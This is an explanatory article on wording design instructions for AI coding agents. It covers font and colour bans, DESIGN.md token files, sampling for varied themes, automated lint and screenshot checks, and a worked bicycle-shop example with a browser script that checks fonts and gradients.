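When Anthropic's typography prompt leads the model to replace a system font with one from Google Fonts, the browser has to download the new font. Until it arrives, the browser either hides the text or shows it in a substitute font, and lines can jump when the fonts are swapped. The prompt also recommends combining very thin and very heavy weights, which can require additional font files. Visitors with a fast connection may not notice. On an internal tool whose network blocks outside servers, the chosen font would never appear.

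These drawbacks follow from how browsers work, but nobody appears to have measured them by comparing pages made with and without the ban. A developer can avoid most of the delay by storing a small font file with the site, and can lift the ban for pages where speed matters more than a distinctive look.

### Legibility and accessibility

The default designs are already hard for some people to use. In *Can Vibe Coding Produce Accessible Websites* (2026), coding agents built websites in 90 baseline runs, and all 90 had text with too little contrast. The same low-contrast colours recurred in secondary text, tables, navigation and buttons, probably because one colour setting can affect a whole site. A poor contrast score on a page made under a ban is therefore not evidence that the ban made the page worse.

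The study also documents instructions that created new barriers, though these were requests to improve accessibility, not bans. Agents with a general accessibility skill gave some controls longer hidden labels for screen readers, programs that read a page aloud. In several runs, these labels no longer contained the words on the screen. Someone who controls a computer by speech might say "click Order" and get no response, because the button's hidden label is "Purchase this item".

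The designs that replace banned ones could be harder to read. Anthropic's typography prompt recommends font weights of 100 or 200, whose thin strokes are hard to read at small sizes. Anthropic's original skill suggested grain overlays, layered transparencies and custom cursors. Textured or moving backgrounds can also make text harder to read. But a thin typeface can work well in a large headline, and no study has compared the legibility of pages made with and without these instructions.

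As a safeguard, Anthropic's current, rewritten skill file requires visible keyboard focus (so that people who don't use a mouse can see where they are), less motion for visitors who have asked for it, and a "visually accessible" page. Automated tools can check some of this, including contrast, and the 90 failures are a reason to run such checks whether or not the prompt contains a ban.

### Bans that apply too widely

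The instruction "No purple" may be meant for gradients behind headlines, but a model could also apply it to a company's purple logo, one line in a chart, or the colour of visited links. There seems to be no published case of this in a design, but experiments with code show how it could happen.

*Pinning Decisions Before Failure* (2026) tested rules written in ordinary language on two models that generate code. Whenever a model failed to follow a rule, the rule did not state which inputs it covered, and the model had interpreted its scope differently from the person who wrote it. Repeated runs of the same request split three to two, so a model could apply a rule in one run and not in the next. Adding other rules also changed how the models interpreted a rule's scope. Both models gave one result for a rule about data types alone and a different one when it came with eleven others.

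The deviations were few, and code with defined inputs differs from a web page, where one colour rule can cover text, pictures and charts. The paper predicts that models will follow a rule less reliably when its scope is open than when it lists the cases it covers, but has not tested this. If the prediction holds for design, "no purple gradients behind text; keep the logo and chart colours" should produce fewer unexpected results than "no purple".

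## Specifying, checking and enforcing a design choice

### What the laboratories advise

Anthropic's *Best practices for prompt engineering* (2025) advises developers to tell a model what to do instead of what not to do, for example by replacing "Do not use markdown in your response" with a request for flowing prose paragraphs. (Markdown is a simple notation for headings, lists and bold text.) Anthropic published no test of one wording against the other. A sample prompt a few lines later in the guide contains "DO NOT use ordered lists or unordered lists", with exceptions, and then describes what to write in place of a list. In documentation from autumn 2025, Anthropic calls positive phrasing one of several "particularly effective" techniques, yet one of the sample design prompts there bans "generic centered layouts, simplistic gradients, and uniform styling".

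OpenAI's design guides also recommend specifying typography and images, but they too include no measurements to support the advice. The independent experiments on wording gave mixed results, so the better argument for the advice is that a positive instruction specifies what should replace the default.

### Design tokens and DESIGN.md

The simplest positive specification is an exact value, such as "set headings in Barlow Condensed" or "make buttons #0B6E4F". The model doesn't have to judge what counts as generic, and a program can check the page against the value. Designers usually name these values and call the named values design tokens. If every button on a site refers to a token called `primary`, changing that token recolours them all.

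DESIGN.md is a file format for giving design tokens to AI agents. It began in Stitch, Google's design tool, and in April 2026 Google released the draft specification for use in other tools. A file starts with a machine-readable list of tokens for colours, text styles, spacing, rounded corners and components, followed by prose explaining when to use them. According to Google's *Stitch's DESIGN.md format is now open-source*, an agent then doesn't have to guess what a colour is for.

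*DesignSpecs* (Wei and Maalej, 2026) collected 17,240 different files of this kind from public code repositories. The typical file defines 65 tokens. Nearly all specify colours and typography, but fewer than half specify components such as buttons. The format's standard section for bans, "Do's and Don'ts", appears in 44% of the files, making it the least common of the eight standard sections.

A specification doesn't guarantee a distinctive design. The font Inter appears in 35% of the files Wei and Maalej studied, compared with 19% for JetBrains Mono. Exact copies of one file, "Apple-design-analysis", appear in 208 repositories. Wei and Maalej could not tell which files people wrote and which Stitch generated. If a model writes the specification, the defaults it would have used on the page can end up in the file, where later agents will treat them as the user's decisions.

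They do not show whether the files help agents build matching interfaces. *Generative UI* did find that pages matched the longer style instructions used in the study. Atlassian, which makes the project tracker Jira, tested DESIGN.md itself. For a conference demonstration, it had Figma Make generate dashboards with and without the file. The evidence is a pair of screenshots, in which the file changed a generic result into one recognisably in Atlassian's style.

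The file worked less well in Atlassian's existing code. The company compared four ways of guiding an agent through a simple task, such as building a log-in screen.

| Guidance | Share of the design system available | Average tokens used | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | About 5% | 4.20 million | 6 min 19 s |
| A server the agent can query about single components | About 80% | 3.75 million | 5 min 1 s |
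| A skill | About 80% | 4.43 million | 5 min 23 s |
| DESIGN.md | About 30% | 7.21 million | 6 min 46 s |

With DESIGN.md, the agent used more tokens than with no guidance at all. Atlassian had cut 2.5 MB of design guidance to 80 KB to fit it into one file, so the agent often read the code of existing components to find what was missing. It also tended to rebuild a button from its description instead of importing the finished one. Atlassian warns that the results are not conclusive, and the table doesn't measure how well the screens matched the design. Still, if a project already has a button component, it is probably better to tell the agent to use it and to keep DESIGN.md for new pages and prototypes.

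### Adding an alternative, or leaving out the name

A prompt can keep the ban and add a replacement, as in "don't use Inter; use Source Sans 3". *Suppressing Pink Elephants with Direct Principle Feedback* (Castricato, Lile and colleagues, 2024) tested prompts of this form in conversation. Each prompt told a chatbot not to mention one topic and to discuss a related one instead, such as British universities rather than American ones. The conversations led naturally towards the banned topic, and sometimes the user asked about it directly.

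| Model | Mentioned the topic with no instruction | Mentioned it when told to discuss the alternative |
|---|---|---|
| OpenHermes 7B | 33% | 36% |
| OpenHermes 13B | 34% | 34% |
| Llama 2 13B Chat | 33% | 25% |
| GPT-4 | 33% | 13% |

Adding an alternative to the ban was not enough to make the two OpenHermes models comply. It may have helped the others, but the experiment did not test the ban alone for comparison. These models are also several generations old. In design, the main reason to add an alternative is to keep the model from substituting another default. But a popular alternative becomes a default itself, as Fraunces did.

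Leaving out the name of a banned item is meant to avoid priming the model. Castricato and colleagues write that mentioning a topic in a prompt makes a model more likely to bring it up, even if the prompt forbids it, but in their own data the rate rose in only one of the four models, by three points. Rana suggested describing the banned word instead of naming it but did not test this. Ramnauth and Scassellati found that such an indirect ban had the same average effect as a direct one.

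For a typeface, an indirect ban would also be harder to follow, because "Avoid the sans-serif most common on software sites" makes the model guess which one the user means. A positive specification, such as "set all text in Source Sans 3", avoids this guesswork without naming the unwanted typeface. The name "Inter" then appears only in a program that checks the page afterwards, if at all.

### Several directions before any code

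If the user has no particular typeface in mind, the model can propose several designs before building one. Much of the evidence for this comes from verbalized sampling, a technique for prompting a model to give, say, five answers with a probability for each. The prompt can also restrict the answers to those with a probability below 10%. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tested the technique mainly on plain text.

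The researchers' explanation begins with the people who rate answers during training. Among answers rated equally correct, raters found the more familiar text more helpful. In a simplified model of training, if several answers are equally good, the probability of each changes according to

new probability ∝ (old probability)^γ, with γ = 1 + α/β.

Here α is the strength of the raters' preference for familiar text, and β is how strongly the training keeps the model close to its earlier behaviour. Both are positive, so γ is greater than 1. Suppose a model initially favours Inter over another typeface by three to one. With γ = 2 (an invented value), the ratio becomes nine to one. This fits Fortier and colleagues' finding that favourites already exist before post-training. Zhang, Yu and colleagues argue that asking for a whole distribution of answers can recover some of the variety this sharpening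 hides.

In creative writing, verbalized sampling produced 1.6 to 2.1 times as much diversity, on one measure, as an ordinary request. People also rated pairs of outputs from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar). Poems scored 1.90 with an ordinary request, 2.07 when the model wrote a list and 2.39 with verbalized sampling. Jokes scored 1.83, 2.93 and 3.01, so asking for a list produced nearly all of their gain.

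The request for several answers may therefore matter more than the probabilities. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared verbalized sampling with a plain request for all possible answers to simple questions. Within 100 answers, GPT-4o covered 92.8% with the plain request and 87.2% with probabilities. Llama 8B covered 92.4% and 93.8%, respectively.

Zhang, Bui and colleagues (2026), in *Enabling Creative Exploration for Vibe Design Agents*, applied the idea to interfaces at Google Labs. Before any coding, a model proposes three themes: one safe, one more refined and one experimental. Each has a main colour, a light or dark mode, a headline font, a body font and a corner radius. The model also gives each theme a weight *p* for how conventional it is, and a separate program then draws theme *k* with probability

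q(k) = p(k)^(1/τ) / Σ p(j)^(1/τ),

where the sum runs over all the themes and τ is a temperature that the developer sets. With weights of 0.65, 0.25 and 0.10, a temperature of 1 keeps those probabilities, while 1.5 changes them to about 55%, 29% and 16%. The model then writes the code at its usual settings, so a higher τ makes an unusual theme more likely without making the code itself more random.

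For 83 short requests, each repeated five times, screenshot similarity fell from 0.68 to 0.54 at a temperature of 2. Without sampling, all five versions of a meditation app had a light sage-green palette and headings in Newsreader, one of the typefaces Anthropic once recommended in place of Inter. With sampling of both themes and pictures, the five versions used four different headline typefaces, and two of the versions were dark. Page structure changed much less than appearance, so this method is better for varying fonts and colours than for avoiding rows of identical cards.

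Sampling made the pages more varied but not consistently better. At a temperature of 2, a judge model chose pages with sampled themes slightly more often than ordinary pages, by 38.8% to 35.3%, but it chose the ordinary pages more often at the other four settings. The same study included a 54-day trial in a live product, with sampling used for both the theme and the prompts for generated pictures. Users asked for corrections in about 38% of conversations with or without sampling. Thumbs-down ratings were 14.6% lower with sampling, but the confidence interval ran from 32.8% lower to 3.5% higher. The extra step reduced the share of tasks finished within 100 seconds from 71.7% to 70.8% and slightly increased server errors.

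The program can choose only among the three themes that the model proposes, and nobody checked whether different users receive the same three. In Anthropic's version, the user chooses among four proposed directions, which has the same limit, but the user can reject all four.

### Checking the code

A program can check every page for particular fonts and colours, however often the model fails to follow the rules about them. Software teams already use linters, programs that scan code for violations of fixed rules. Atlassian pairs its design guidance with lint rules, which use no model tokens and report errors for the agent to correct.

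A text search is unreliable because the same value can appear in several forms. According to *DesignEvo* (2026), a project may store its styles in tokens, CSS variables, ready-made utility classes or individual declarations. A search for `#7c3aed` will miss a button whose colour is set to `var(--accent)`. Reading each element's computed style in the browser avoids this problem.

DESIGN.md has its own linter, but it checks the specification instead of the page. According to Nous Research's *DESIGN.md Skill*, it tests the file's structure and colour contrast, which can catch mistakes early. Among the files that define components, 43% have at least one combination of text and background with contrast below the recommended 4.5 to 1. But a file can pass the linter and the agent can still ignore it, for example by building the page in Inter.

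### Reviewing screenshots

Some design faults are easier to see on the rendered page than to find in its code. *Learning to Detect UI Principle Violations via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that a page can pass every functional test and still have misaligned columns or unclear emphasis. A model that accepts images can identify such problems in a screenshot.

In *ScreenProof*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how reliably models find visual faults in phone screens. They inserted known faults into the screens' code, such as overlapping text or one square button among round ones, and asked models to mark each fault on a screenshot. They also included 607 screens with no inserted fault. The researchers, most of whom work for the phone maker OPPO, trained their own small model, ProofJudge, for the task.

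| Judge | Clean real screens flagged | Clean generated pages flagged | General faults found | Style inconsistencies found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 18% | 18% | 38% | 41% |
| gpt-6.1-sol | 38% | 36% | 45% | 32% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 62% | 82% | 49% | 49% |
| ProofJudge | 2% | 9% | 59% | 25% |

Claude Opus 5.5 found the most style inconsistencies but also reported faults on most clean pages. An agent that acted on every report from Opus would keep changing pages that had no faults. ProofJudge raised few false alarms but missed three quarters of the inconsistencies.

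None of these judges had to decide whether a page looked generic. A page with Inter, a purple gradient and three identical cards can be consistent, so a judge that looks for inconsistencies should pass it. A reviewer needs the user's specification to know that the gradient is unwanted.

### Drafting first and revising afterwards

A model can also write a page without the ban and then revise it to follow the ban. In the experiment with trivial bans, working in this order preserved much of the content that was otherwise lost.

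Sun and colleagues tested interface revision by giving gpt-6.1-sol the code and screenshots of 85 pages, each with one inconsistent colour, corner or surface, and of 40 clean pages. When told only to fix whatever didn't match, it repaired 95% of the faults but also altered 12% of the clean pages. When told exactly which element was wrong, it again repaired 95% and altered none of the clean pages. When given Gemini 4 Argon's reports, which were often mistaken, it repaired only 55% and altered 15% of the clean pages.

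A wrong report can therefore be worse than no report when the agent is revising a page. The reports that worked best gave the exact element and property to change, and a program that finds a heading in Inter can report both. But for every fault in the test, the correct value appeared elsewhere on the same page. If the whole page is in the wrong typeface, the agent has no correct example to copy, so it also needs the specification. If the whole layout is wrong, the agent may have to start again.

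### Blocking words and training the model

Constrained decoding prevents violations while the model writes. In the Taboo experiments by Candussio and colleagues, blocking tokens in advance let no forbidden words through. Rana suggests filtering the finished text for words that a model strongly prefers. A website builder that runs its own model could block every typeface outside a permitted list, but only where the code names a font, so that blocking Inter doesn't also block "interactive". Colours are harder to block because the same shade can be written in many ways, and no list of forbidden words would rule out identical cards. People who use a hosted design tool usually cannot control decoding.

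A developer can instead train the model to obey bans. Castricato and colleagues generated 162,000 conversations in which a chatbot mentioned a forbidden topic. A model criticised and rewrote the last reply in each conversation. The researchers then trained two OpenHermes models to prefer the rewritten replies. Under a ban, the smaller model mentioned the topic 17% of the time, down from 36%, and the larger model 15%, down from 34%. GPT-4's rate was 13%. With no ban in the prompt, both trained models still mentioned the topic 34% of the time, so they had learned to follow a ban supplied by the user rather than to avoid particular topics permanently. The researchers did not test bans on whole categories or on several items at once.

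Later work measured a drawback of permanent avoidance. In *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?*, Agarwal (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B to leave garlic, butter, heavy cream, soy sauce and sugar out of its recipes. One version learned by imitating recipes with these ingredients replaced, and another by being rewarded for omitting them. When asked which ingredients it would choose, the original model avoided all five for 4% of dishes, compared with about 90% for the imitating version and 92% for the rewarded one.

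But the training also affected answers about other people's cooking. When asked what a professional chef would put in a traditional dish, the untrained model named at least one of the five ingredients 93% of the time. The version trained by imitation did so 36% of the time, and the version trained with rewards did so 14% of the time. Agarwal tried rewarding the model for avoiding the ingredients itself while still naming them for the chef, but it went back to using them almost everywhere.

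A model trained never to choose Inter might similarly make mistakes about a site that already uses it. Retraining would also lag behind the lists of unwanted fonts, which have changed within months. Teaching a model to follow whatever ban the user writes seems more useful, and is closer to what Castricato and colleagues did.

### One prompt, rewritten

Suppose a bicycle repair shop wants a website, and the owner's prompt ends with "never use Inter, no purple gradients, don't look generic". The owner first has to decide what the shop does want. Customers mostly visit to find out what a repair costs and when they can bring the bicycle in, so the page should open with that information. The owner chooses two typefaces and a dark green from the shop's sign. In the DESIGN.md format, the choices look like this:

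```yaml
---
name: Canal Street Cycles
colors:
  primary: "#0B6E4F"
  on-primary: "#FFFFFF"
  surface: "#FFFFFF"
  on-surface: "#1B1F23"
typography:
  headline-lg: {fontFamily: Barlow Condensed, fontSize: 48px}
  body-md: {fontFamily: Source Sans 3, fontSize: 17px}
rounded: {md: 4px}
---
```

The prose below the tokens could read: "Open with one table of common repairs, their prices and the next free appointment. Use Barlow Condensed for headings and Source Sans 3 for everything else. Use green only for buttons and links." White text on this green has a contrast ratio of about 6.3 to 1, well above the recommended minimum.

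Two bans remain: no other typefaces, and no gradients.

| Original instruction | What replaces it | Can a program check it? |
|---|---|---|
| Never use Inter | Two named typefaces and no others | Yes |
| No purple gradients | Named flat colours and no gradients | Yes, for gradients made in CSS |
| Don't look generic | Prices and appointments first, in one table | Only whether the table is there |

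The ban on gradients is wider than the original because "purple" is hard to define in a program. A common violet, `#7c3aed`, has a hue of 262 degrees on the colour wheel, and a common indigo, `#6366f1`, has a hue of 239. A rule that catches both by hue alone will also catch pure blue, which is at 240. The shop doesn't need gradients, so banning them all is simpler. A company with a blue gradient in its branding would have to list the permitted colours instead.

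This program runs in the browser with the finished page open:

```js
await document.fonts.ready;

const clean = name => name.replace(/["']/g, "").trim().toLowerCase();
const allowed = ["barlow condensed", "source sans 3"];
const problems = [];

for (const el of document.querySelectorAll("body, body *")) {
  for (const part of [null, "::before", "::after"]) {
    const style = getComputedStyle(el, part);
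    const font = clean(style.fontFamily.split(",")[0]);
    if (!allowed.includes(font)) problems.push([el, "font", font]);
    if (style.backgroundImage.includes("gradient("))
      problems.push([el, "gradient", style.backgroundImage]);
  }
}

const loaded = [...document.fonts]
  .filter(face => face.status === "loaded")
  .map(face => clean(face.family));
for (const name of allowed)
  if (!loaded.includes(name)) problems.push([document.body, "not loaded", name]);

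console.log(problems);
```

The loop reads the first-choice font and the background of every element, including decorative additions that exist only in the CSS. The program ignores Inter if it is only a fallback, and it does not mistake the word "interactive" for the font. It can also find fonts that the page's code never mentions. Browsers usually give buttons a system font unless the CSS sets another, so a button whose font was never set might appear in the list as Arial. The last part of the program confirms that both typefaces have loaded, since otherwise visitors would see a substitute.

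The program cannot detect a gradient inside a photograph or drawing. It checks only what is on the page when it runs, so someone has to run it again with menus open and on other pages. If the shop used an icon font, the font's name would have to go on the permitted list. The agent can run the program after each change and correct the elements it lists.

No such program can decide whether the page looks generic, so someone has to look at it and decide. The owner could try Shadeed's test and replace the text with a hairdresser's prices. A price table would suit a hairdresser too, so the page might fail the test and still be right for the shop. The owner could also calculate the page's similarity to ten pages made from the plain request, using a score like the one Rusia and colleagues developed. That would measure how unusual the structure is, but a broken page can also be unusual.

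### When a ban is the better instruction

A ban works well when one thing is unacceptable and almost anything else will do. For example, the law in many countries restricts the use of the red cross emblem, so a private clinic's prompt should include "do not use a red cross". A heart, a leaf or no symbol would all be fine, and specifying one symbol would rule out good options for no reason. It doesn't matter if the model usually picks a heart instead, because the aim is to stay within the law, not to look unusual.

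Brand and technical limits can both forbid one thing and leave the other options open. A company may forbid a competitor's shade of orange but allow every other colour. An internal tool on a network that blocks outside servers needs the rule "load no files from other domains", but the developer doesn't care which local typeface the model uses. A program can check the rule about files by recording the page's network requests.

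Cheng (2026) offers theoretical support for bans of this kind in *Via Negativa for AI Alignment*, arguing that prohibitions are discrete, finite and independently verifiable, while preferences are much harder to define. The argument is about training feedback, not prompts, but the distinction applies to both. "Do not use a red cross" is discrete and verifiable, while "don't look generic" is a preference worded as a prohibition.

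Legal limits also need stronger enforcement than matters of taste. If a model follows a rule on 98% of pages, that may satisfy a designer who dislikes the font Inter, but a clinic with a thousand pages would have about twenty with a forbidden red cross. The clinic could supply an approved set of icons and have a program reject any others. A person would still need to check the photographs and illustrations, where a red cross might appear on a bag or an ambulance.
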